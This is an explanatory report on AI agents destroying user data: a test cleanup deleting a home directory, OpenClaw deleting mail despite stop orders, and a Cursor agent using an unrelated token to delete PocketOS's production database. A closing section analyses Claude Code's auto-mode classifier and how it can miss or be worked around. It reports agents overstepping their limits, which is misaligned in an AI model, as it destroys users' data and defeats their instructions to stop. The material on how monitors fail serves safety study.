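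Guillemot's summary is that the safeguard "didn't work". Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives a more detailed and slightly different explanation. In its account, the check correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, and the deletion happened afterwards, when the test cleaned up after itself. The test and the cleanup used the same variable name. A variable is a name that stands for a stored value, and a simplified script shows how reusing one can do this:

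1. The test creates a scratch folder and stores its location in `target`, so that the cleanup can remove it later.
2. The test stores the location of the home directory in `target` and asks the safe delete script to delete it.
3. The safe delete script refuses, so the test passes.
4. The cleanup runs an ordinary delete command on `target`, which still holds the location of the home directory.

If this is what happened, the safeguard worked but made no difference because the cleanup didn't go through it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation would have required the cleanup to pass the same check.

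Tom's Hardware also suggests that the switch of models contributed, because Fable is better at coding and might have caught the mistake. This is conjecture, since nobody seems to have rerun the job with both models to see how often each makes the error. Opus 4.8 also spotted the danger from symbolic links, and a stronger model can still delete files by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes how the next model up deleted another home directory.

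Guillemot stopped the command too late to save the directory, which held 700 GB according to Tom's Hardware, including a week of work. He had no daily backup, but he got most of the data back. Many files were on GitHub, and fragments of others survived in Git, in the package manager Nix, in the agents' session logs and in `/tmp`, which the script had not touched. Codex pieced the fragments together, including some from the junk that Guillemot had wanted to delete.

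The agent could delete anything in the home directory, but it needed only a temporary folder and a dummy home directory to develop and test the tool. A virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer inside the real one, could have supplied both. It would have taken some time to set up, and the test would have been less realistic because Guillemot's other agents would not have been running inside it. He would still have had to install the finished tool on his real machine, where a remaining fault could do the same damage. A separate account would also have protected his files, but it suits this job less well because Linux normally lets an ordinary account delete only its own files in `/tmp`. The tool could not have used that account to clean up after agents running under his own.

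### An instruction lost in a large inbox

In February, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The same arrangement had worked for weeks on what she called her "toy" inbox.

Yue's real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction. Willison quotes Yue's explanation that compaction dropped her original instruction. The agent then went from suggesting deletions to carrying them out.

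Willison describes screenshots that show her trying to stop the agent by chat. At six in the evening she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes her as saying she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Krebs on Security (2026) gives the same account.

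Because OpenClaw queues messages, an order to stop may have had to wait behind the work it was meant to interrupt, though it is unclear whether that happened here. An order sent by chat also depends on the same gateway and model that are doing the damage, whereas the process can be stopped on the computer without them.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, said on stage that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". According to the first TechRadar article, it deleted and archived hundreds of emails, which is a smaller loss, partly because archived emails can still be retrieved.

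Yue's only safeguard was a sentence in the conversation, and whether it remained there depended on how much mail the agent read. Her trial run on a small inbox could not test this. If the mail service had enforced the limit through a permission, the size of the inbox would not have mattered.

The agent could read, archive and delete Yue's mail, but the task required only reading it and writing a list of suggestions. A read-only login for the mailbox would have prevented the loss. Yue would then have had to delete the messages herself or grant a second permission after checking the list. That is a real drawback, because clearing thousands of messages by hand is much of the work she wanted to delegate.

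The limits that protect a computer would have done little to protect her email, because it was stored on a server and the agent was using her login.

| | Craig's project | Guillemot's home directory | Yue's mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account on the computer | Prevents the loss if it can only read the live files | Prevents it | No help with the same mail login |
| Read-only mount (a folder attached so that programs can't change it) | Prevents it | Prevents it | No help |
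| Virtual machine | Prevents it if the live files stay outside or are read-only | Prevents it | No help with the same mail login |
| Snapshot of the disk | Restores the files | Restores the files | No help for mail on a server |
| Remote backup | Restores files up to the last copy | Restores files up to the last copy | Helps only if it includes the mail |

### Careless users or unsafe defaults

Many readers blamed the owners. An automatic summary of the comments on Craig's post called the incident "a major skill issue", and readers of Tom's Hardware criticized Guillemot just as harshly for having no backup. Yue blamed herself, calling it a "rookie mistake" in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* and saying that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Centrum.cz points out that Claude Code lets users narrow its permissions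 by allowing or forbidding individual tools and controlling which folders it can reach. OpenClaw's creator had said that his software was unfinished.

The opposing view is that the defaults are unsafe. Craig and Yue had each told the agent to leave alone the things it later deleted, and Guillemot hadn't asked for a test on his home directory. Crawford asked how anyone could delegate to these systems with confidence if someone in Yue's position had trouble. She also warned of "accountability laundering", in which a company excuses itself by blaming the algorithm.

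Backups would have let Craig and Guillemot recover what they lost, but they wouldn't have stopped either script. Carelessness therefore better explains why the losses were hard to repair than why they happened. There is a stronger case for blaming the software's defaults for the deletions themselves. People who assign a task in plain language will expect a plain-language restriction to hold, and the software let the agent act as if it had never received one. A stricter default would also burden users whose agents never delete the wrong thing, and how much burden is justified depends partly on how often these accidents happen.

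These cases are self-reported anecdotes, and they don't show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the sessions in which an agent deleted files and nothing went wrong. People who lose everything are also more likely to post about it. Other self-reported cases suggest that the problem isn't confined to one year or one company. Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Claude Code added `~/`, the shorthand for the user's home directory, to a command for deleting three project folders. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project and losing 700 GB from the laptop's main drive.

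### Backups and snapshots

An owner who doesn't want to restrict an agent can make its deletions reversible by keeping a recent copy of everything. The agent can then keep wide access to the files, and if it makes a bad deletion, the owner loses at most the work done since the last copy and the time spent restoring from it.

A snapshot preserves the state of a disk at one moment. When a program later changes or deletes a file, the file system keeps the old data, so taking a snapshot is quick and at first uses little space. Some commenters suggested the Windows version, Shadow Copy, to Craig, but it helps only if it was running before the accident. If he had taken hourly snapshots and they had survived, he would have lost at most an hour's work.

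Snapshots keep deleted data, which uses disk space. Guillemot was trying to free space, so he would have had to exclude `/tmp` from the snapshots. Snapshots are also usually stored on the same disk as the originals, so they are lost if the disk fails. An agent with administrator rights may be able to delete them.

A backup on another disk or a remote service survives a broken laptop, but the agent must also be unable to alter or delete it. A command running under the owner's account can delete files on a plugged-in external disk as easily as in any other folder. A sync service may copy the deletion, and a GitHub token with broad rights can let an agent overwrite the history stored there. The safest arrangement keeps old versions that the owner's everyday login can't erase, but it requires managing a second account and usually paying a monthly fee.

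Trying to recover deleted files without a backup may fail. Guillemot mostly succeeded, but Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* reports that the user in the 2025 home-directory case recovered nothing, because the solid-state disk had already wiped the freed space. Docker sells software for isolating programs and has an interest in such stories, but solid-state disks do commonly wipe freed space.

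A nightly backup of the piano tuner's laptop would make it much safer for her to let an agent reorganise her invoices. She would need a separate copy of her mail. Neither would help if the agent sent a private letter to the wrong customer. A laptop backup also doesn't cover data that exists only on a remote service, such as the production database at PocketOS that an agent could delete with its token.

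## PocketOS and the token that could delete a production database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the company's production database, the live database of its customers' current records, which was hosted by Railway. Nobody had asked the agent to work on production. It gained access with a token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses.

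### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk storage that Railway attaches to a service. It needed a token to do that, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

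The agent then used `curl`, a command-line program for sending web requests, to call Railway's API, which lets other programs control a Railway account. The request contained the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. This deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. Crane says it took nine seconds.

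Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, prints the same request and also says that the agent found the token on the customer's machine. The two companies disagree about the blame but agree on what the agent did, so its actions are well established, though why it took them is less certain.

The staging repair may have reached production because the agent's request specified a volume but no environment. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is that volume in one environment, such as staging. If staging and production shared the volume's ID, a deletion meant for staging would have applied to both. The agent later said it had failed to check whether they shared the ID, and neither company's account establishes whether they did.

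### When it happened and what came back

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in the AI Incident Database. Crane's article, published that Saturday, also places it "yesterday afternoon". The ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, apparently counting from the article's publication. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* wrongly dates the incident to May.

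Press accounts also differ on how much data PocketOS recovered, mainly because the amount changed over the weekend. On Saturday the company was running on a three-month-old backup. Drivers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Techzine reports that the recent months "could not be fully recovered", which fits what was known at that point.

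On Sunday Crane announced that he had been in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and had his data back. Leib reports that both men said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". No outsider seems to have checked. But Crane had already contacted lawyers and had little reason to exaggerate Railway's help, so PocketOS probably recovered everything on the volume, and the lasting damage was about two days of disruption.

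It is less clear which copy Railway restored. Abdelwahab says both that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer and that the agent's call only made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

### What the token was for and what it allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses that lead to PocketOS's services. But its scope, the set of operations Railway would accept from anyone holding it, was far wider. When a request arrives, the API checks whose token it is and whether that person may perform the operation. Crane was allowed to delete volumes, so anyone holding his token could delete them too. All authority beyond managing domains was excess, and the staging job needed none of the token's authority.

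Railway's tokens can be limited by environment and resource but not by operation, so Crane was only partly right when he complained that they can't be limited by any of the three. Railway's *Public API* lists three types of token: an account token covers everything its owner can do, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one environment in one project. According to Abdelwahab, Crane's was an account token. These are easy to create by mistake. In *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, another customer, jjao, explains that leaving the workspace field blank produces an account-wide token, and calls this "slightly unintuitive". Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to fill in the form gave more access than the work required.

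None of the three token types can be restricted to one kind of action. Railway also supports OAuth, which lets an outside app ask the user for specific permissions, but the permissions in Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* are broad roles such as viewer, member and administrator, and none covers domains alone. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a Railway employee told a customer, brezzy1337, that personal tokens skip even that permission check. The customer had asked for tokens that could be limited to reading, to creating, or to a list of operations.

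Some other hosts already offered tokens limited to certain actions. DigitalOcean (2024) replaced a choice between read access and full access with permissions for single actions, such as creating a server. Cloudflare (2026) offers a token that can end users' sessions but can't change other settings. In August 2026, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to keep an agent from deleting production data. The accepted answer was that Railway had none.

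### Two ways to delete the same volume

Someone who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to cancel. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains that the server first checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor login, asks for the second factor. It then schedules the deletion for 48 hours later and emails the administrators. If one of them cancels, the server restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data when the time is up.

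The code that starts this process deletes immediately unless the code calling it requests a delay and supplies a user and a reviewed change. The API route evidently didn't request one. There was a case for immediate deletion, because people write automated scripts on the assumption that an operation is finished when the API reports success. Railway wasn't unusual, either. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that deletion through its API "cannot be undone".

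Railway's staff knew about the difference before the PocketOS incident. In *Postgress volume lost*, posted on 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting a production database with the same API call after choosing the wrong one of two volumes. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours applied only to deletions from the dashboard. The customer had asked for any copy Railway's infrastructure might hold, but the reply didn't mention disaster backups. Crane got his data back after a post that drew millions of views, so other customers could hardly have counted on the same recovery.

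Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to its API, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. A delay doesn't help if an agent overwrites a database's contents without deleting its volume. For that case, Railway added a command in September that restores a database to an earlier moment as a separate service and leaves the original unchanged (*Changelog #0306*, 2026).

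The 48-hour delay has been a nuisance to some customers. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, an anonymous user had deleted an OpenClaw installation but couldn't set up a new one because the old volume still counted towards the storage limit. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon kept repeating a deletion that had already worked, since the success message didn't mention the wait. An agent could easily do the same. Railway told a third customer, in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), that nobody could shorten the delay, which means that an agent can't skip it either.

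### Changing one thing at a time

Four features of the set-up contributed to the loss: the token's scope, the agent's ability to read it, immediate deletion, and backups on the same volume as the data. If PocketOS or Railway had changed just one of them, the loss might have been smaller or avoided, even if the agent had behaved the same way.

If the token had been limited to domain operations, Railway would have refused the request, and the agent could still have done its job. But Railway didn't offer such a token. The narrowest one, a project token, covered a single environment. The domains presumably led to the live service, so Crane would have needed a token for production, and nothing in Railway's description suggests that such a token couldn't delete a volume there. It would have protected PocketOS's other projects but probably not this database, so Abdelwahab's remark that "the right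 scope existed" is too generous to Railway.

If the agent had been unable to read the token, it would have had no credential to send unless it found another. PocketOS could have run the agent in a sandbox containing only the staging project. The job didn't require the domain token, so hiding it would at most have interrupted the work while the agent asked someone about the mismatch. Hiding the token is harder when an agent's job is to manage domains, because the agent then needs a way to use the token without reading it, such as an access gateway.

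With a 48-hour delay, the agent could still have requested the deletion and the database might still have gone offline, but Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes and could have cancelled in time. This protection only works if somebody notices the request before the delay ends. It can also slow an agent that has to delete a volume and build a replacement, as the customers with storage limits found.

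With a daily backup stored elsewhere, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings instead of three months, and could have started restoring on Friday without waiting for Railway. The backup would not have prevented the deletion or the outage. Keeping separate backups doesn't limit what the agent can do, except that its token must not also work for the Railway API call that deletes backups.

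| Single change | Does the deletion go through? | Data lost | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token limited to domains | No | None | Nothing |
| Token out of the agent's reach | No, unless it finds another credential | None | Nothing the job needed, though it may have to ask for help |
| 48-hour delay | Only if nobody cancels | None if someone cancels | Some speed when it has to replace a volume |
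| Backups stored elsewhere | Yes | Changes since the last backup | Nothing |

### Written rules and the "confession"

PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, and Cursor added its own. One of these rules, which the agent quoted afterwards, prohibited destructive `git` commands unless the user explicitly asked for them. Read literally, it didn't cover a request to a hosting company. A better-worded rule might have made the deletion less likely, but no program would have checked the command against it. No program enforced Yue's instruction to OpenClaw either. A commenter called maxbond makes this point, classing prompts as an administrative control rather than an engineering one, in jeremyccrane's Hacker News thread *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*.

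A written rule also depends on the agent having correct information. An agent that obeys an order to leave production alone will still delete a production volume if it mistakes the volume for a staging one. Even so, the answer dimau accepted in August recommended instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, the same kind of safeguard that had failed at PocketOS.

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this reply as a confession, "the agent on the record", but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The conversation by then contained the rules, the command and Crane's question, and a model can write a plausible apology from those even if the reasons it gives had nothing to do with the deletion.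 The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot.

Chat with an agent can be misleading about what happened, as well as why. In May, danniel-porto (2026) concluded from a conversation with Railway's own agent that the agent had erased a database, and reported this in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* Railway's support bot replied that the customer's screenshots showed the change as "Discarded", so it had never taken effect. Railway's agent can only propose such changes for a user to review.

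Parts of the PocketOS confession could be checked against the session log, which would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation and what it wrote just before sending the request. Someone would have to rerun the task many times, with and without each factor, to find out whether the wording of a rule or the missing environment name made the difference.

### The dispute over blame

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that didn't work against destructive actions, and called Railway's failures "arguably worse" because they affected all its customers. He left the model's share of the blame for later. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called an old part of the API. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

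Others held PocketOS responsible. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. Crane describes no such decision. He had set the agent to work on staging, but it could read a stored token that had access to production. He says he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. That is a fair defence of storing it, given what Railway concedes about its form, but it doesn't excuse his failure to keep a recent copy of the data elsewhere. Railway's *Backups* warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups", a line Crane himself quotes.

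The model made a bad choice. It didn't understand the staging problem, and it could have reported the mismatch and stopped. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, still calls the incident "an access control failure" in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*. His company sells access controls, but he has a point, because a narrower token or a hidden one would have stopped the same model from making the same mistake.

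Railway's defence is weakest on immediate deletion. Abdelwahab argues that agents, unlike people, have no real sense of how much damage a command can do, but antjanlaban had made much the same mistake eleven days earlier, apparently without an agent. Railway had already built the deletion delay, its staff knew that the API bypassed it, and the company fixed this within days of the story becoming public.

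## Claude Code's move from approval prompts to automatic review

Unlike Railway's 48-hour delay, an approval prompt lets a person approve or reject an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, so nobody could start a large task and walk away. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second model makes most approval decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. Current versions start interactive sessions in it on every plan.

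### Four ways to run it

In Claude Code, the permission mode determines whether the agent has to ask before it acts, and the sandbox determines what an action can reach once it runs. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several combinations, four of which matter most here.

| | What runs without asking | Interruption | Set-up | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask each time (manual mode) | Reading files | Frequent | None | The user approves something harmful out of habit |
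| Sandbox | Commands that stay inside its limits | When a command needs something outside them | Settings for each new folder or website | Damage inside the limits, or through tools the sandbox doesn't cover |
| Skip all checks | Nearly everything | Almost none | None, though Anthropic says to use a container or virtual machine | Anything the account permits |
| Auto mode | Whatever the rules and the second model allow | Occasional | Little | Harmful actions that the second model lets through |

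The sandbox relies on the operating system, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Every program that a command starts is under the same limits. According to Anthropic, commands can read and change files in the working folder but can't change files elsewhere. Their internet traffic goes through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows or refuses each website by name. Anthropic adds that the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what a command sends to a permitted site.

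Owners can easily overestimate this protection. Like the sandbox in Codex, the built-in one covers shell commands but not third-party tools. If it can't start, perhaps because a Linux machine lacks a package, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code may also retry it outside, provided the user approves or a rule allows it. Owners can turn off both fallbacks. The main drawback is upkeep, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring and any job that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

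The third way is to start Claude Code with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting. Even then, it normally stops when it recognises a command to delete the home directory, the folder that Guillemot lost. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands and doesn't replace a sandbox.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many harmless prompts that they stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97 per cent. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most prompts are probably for routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, so they do read some requests. But users may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather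 than dangerous, so the two rates don't measure quite the same kind of attention.

Users' settings are stronger evidence. By June 2026 about half of active terminal users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many had allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice permits almost anything. About 62 per cent of users had at some point either skipped all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic considers turning them off acceptable in containers but doesn't say how many of those sessions ran in one, and for sessions outside containers the practical alternative to auto mode was no review.

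### How auto mode decides on a call

Claude Code handles a proposed tool call in a fixed order:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the call, and a narrow allow rule usually lets it run. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to permit any program, because the riskiest commands would otherwise skip review.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder. Changes to a few protected files, including Claude Code's own settings, still need review.
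3. It sends almost everything else to the second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests and calls to third-party tools.

The classifier is another Claude model, currently Sonnet 5 by default. It reads the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes the tools' outputs, where prompt injections usually arrive. If instructions in a web page lead the agent to upload a password file, the classifier sees an upload that the user didn't request, without seeing the page.

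Anthropic also tested other inputs for the classifier. It did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped when it could also read the agent's messages and the tool outputs. With only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had clearly requested.

Without the outputs, the classifier lacks some of the context it needs to judge an action. Suppose the piano tuner asks Claude Code to send the quarter's total to her accountant, and the agent finds the address in her contacts file. The classifier receives only an email to an address that the tuner never typed. It can't determine whether the agent looked the address up, made it up or took it from a stranger's message. Anthropic accepts this limitation to make the classifier more resistant to prompt injection, and has since restored a few facts from sources the agent doesn't control. For example,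 before a command that could discard unfinished work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most calls pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags a call, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. This second stage is meant to approve safe calls that the first one stopped, and running it only on flagged calls limits the computation needed.

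In the March design, more than twenty default rules told the classifier what to block, in four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting a project's shared history, mass-deleting cloud storage, sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Disabling logs, installing a new login key, changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code copied from an outside project, searching for usable tokens |
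| Bypassing review or affecting others | Releasing software to production, changing jobs or resources that the agent didn't create |

The agent at PocketOS crossed one of these boundaries when it searched for a token after a credential error. Anthropic's list of examples includes an almost identical incident from its own staff's use of Claude Code. The rules have grown longer and more specific since March. For example, they now cover deleting temporary files by wildcard and deleting a folder whose name is stored in a variable that the classifier can't trace. Anthropic has relaxed some other rules, so the agent can now usually push changes to a project's main branch.

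A user can authorise many blocked actions, but only by being specific. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and permission to force-push (overwrite shared history) must name the branch. Restrictions are easier to set. If the user says "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. But the classifier finds this instruction by rereading the conversation, so the restriction is lost if compaction removes the instruction, as happened with Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic tells users who want a "hard guarantee" to write a deny rule.

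When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, as in OpenClaw's workspace mode. Both modes bring in the user after three blocks in a row, and Claude Code also does so after twenty blocks in a session. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. If a run reached either limit with no user to ask, the March version ended the process, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

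### The March 2026 evaluation

A classifier can block a safe call or let a dangerous one run, and Anthropic measured both kinds of mistake. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

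The classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions (17 per cent), which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent for the true miss rate on such actions. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

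The practical effect of these rates depends on how rare dangerous calls are. If an agent makes 10,000 calls and 10 are dangerous, a 17 per cent miss rate lets 1.7 of the 10 run on average, and a 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate blocks about 40 of the 9,990 safe calls. The first stage alone would have missed 6.6 per cent of the dangerous calls and blocked 8.5 per cent of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous calls that run, out of 10 | Safe calls blocked, out of 9,990 |
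|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 | 0 |
| First stage alone | Fewer than 1 | About 850 |
| Both stages | About 2 | About 40 |

The second stage therefore prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through roughly one more dangerous call. Of the 48 or so remaining blocks, only about 8 stop a dangerous call. If dangerous calls were ten times as common, about two in three of the same classifier's blocks would be correct.

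The number of blocks is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a classifier prevents. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10 per cent of recent sessions on one team at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. If dangerous calls are as rare as in the example, most of those blocks were false alarms, though these do little harm if the agent finds another way to do the job.

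In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who actually examined every action.

### The August 2026 study

Anthropic then tried to measure how well people examine actions. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command.

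The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode had allowed. That leaves 110 that neither stopped. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands that came early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

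The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is what approval fatigue would produce, but it could also partly reflect who the testers were. Someone who clicks through everything may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each prompt, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous one.

The setting was also artificial. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. But they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more alert than usual. Developers at their own desks would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match auto mode's 89 per cent. Even if the exact human rate is wrong, the study makes it hard to believe that routine prompts offer much protection.

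The study is weaker evidence of how good auto mode is. The 89 per cent depends on which commands Anthropic chose, and the company was testing its own product. The study also doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands, which matters because a reviewer that refused every command would score 100 per cent but be useless.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes work, so the agent may have had more chances to do serious harm in the manual sessions.

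The productivity figures have the same weakness. Among companies that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25 per cent more pull requests, but keen users may have switched first, and they might have produced more in any mode. Pull requests also vary in size and quality. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, which is a more direct measure of what fewer prompts should achieve. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests when it stopped at 5 a.m.

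Even the satisfied customers Anthropic chose for its article keep some decisions for themselves. Engineers at Nuro deny recursive deletes outright. When he works on production systems, one engineer at Gusto turns off auto mode and checks each call himself. A manager at Garner Health stops auto mode from approving emails and chat messages to other people.

### Tests by outsiders

Two groups of researchers have independently tested auto mode, and both found larger gaps than Anthropic's figures suggest. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, studied commands whose text doesn't reveal their effects. Their example is a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. A settings file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it can remove only files that the computer can recreate in one project and the source code in another. A reviewer that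 reads only the command can't tell which will happen.

In 682 coding tasks that each contained a danger, 14.8 per cent ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7 per cent for an agent with no approval step. In 102 tasks where the harm lay inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7 and 71.6 per cent. The test ran the real Claude Code program but used other companies' models as the agent and classifier, and the agent with no approval step ran in a different harness. The results therefore point to a weakness in the design rather than measure how often the shipped product fails, because a classifier that never sees what the agent read will often lack the information needed to predict what a project's own script does.

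The researchers' alternative first runs each command in a disposable copy of the environment, without network access, and shows the reviewer what changed. In Claude Code, with the same models, this cut the harm rate to 10.0 per cent in the first set of tasks and 6.9 per cent in the second. It suits local file changes best, because an action such as sending an email can't be tried out and then undone.

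Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, came closer to measuring excess authority itself. They took 97 ordinary office tasks, such as updating a rent payment, and tested each defence on thousands of tool calls that the tasks didn't need. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, so an unnecessary bank transfer counted far more than an unnecessary look at a calendar. Auto mode allowed 30 per cent of this weighted total, while four other defences allowed 8 to 13 per cent.

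Auto mode rarely got in the way of legitimate work, though. It lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.4 percentage points, while the others lowered it by between zero and 46 points. It also refused at most 2.5 per cent of legitimate calls, fewer than any of the others did on the same calls. Part of the difference comes from its purpose, which is to look for dangerous actions that the user didn't authorise, not to work out the smallest set of permissions for a task. The researchers also had to instruct the agent to propose each call, because Anthropic doesn't offer the classifier separately, and the tasks weren't the programming work that Claude Code is mainly for.

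### The case for fixed rules

Critics of auto mode mostly accept that approval prompts work badly, but they object to Anthropic replacing them with another model. When auto mode came out, Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by AI-based defences against prompt injection because they may not give the same answer twice. Backslash Security, a security vendor, likewise warns that the classifier might judge an identical call differently on a second try. An agent that keeps trying could then get through by luck, and the limits of three and twenty blocks reduce that chance without removing it. Willison wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict file access and network connections.

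The August results only partly persuaded Willison (2026). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he agreed that automatic review is better than constant prompting, but noted that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through and asked for more independent confirmation. He responded by working harder to keep harmful tools and sensitive data out of an agent's reach.

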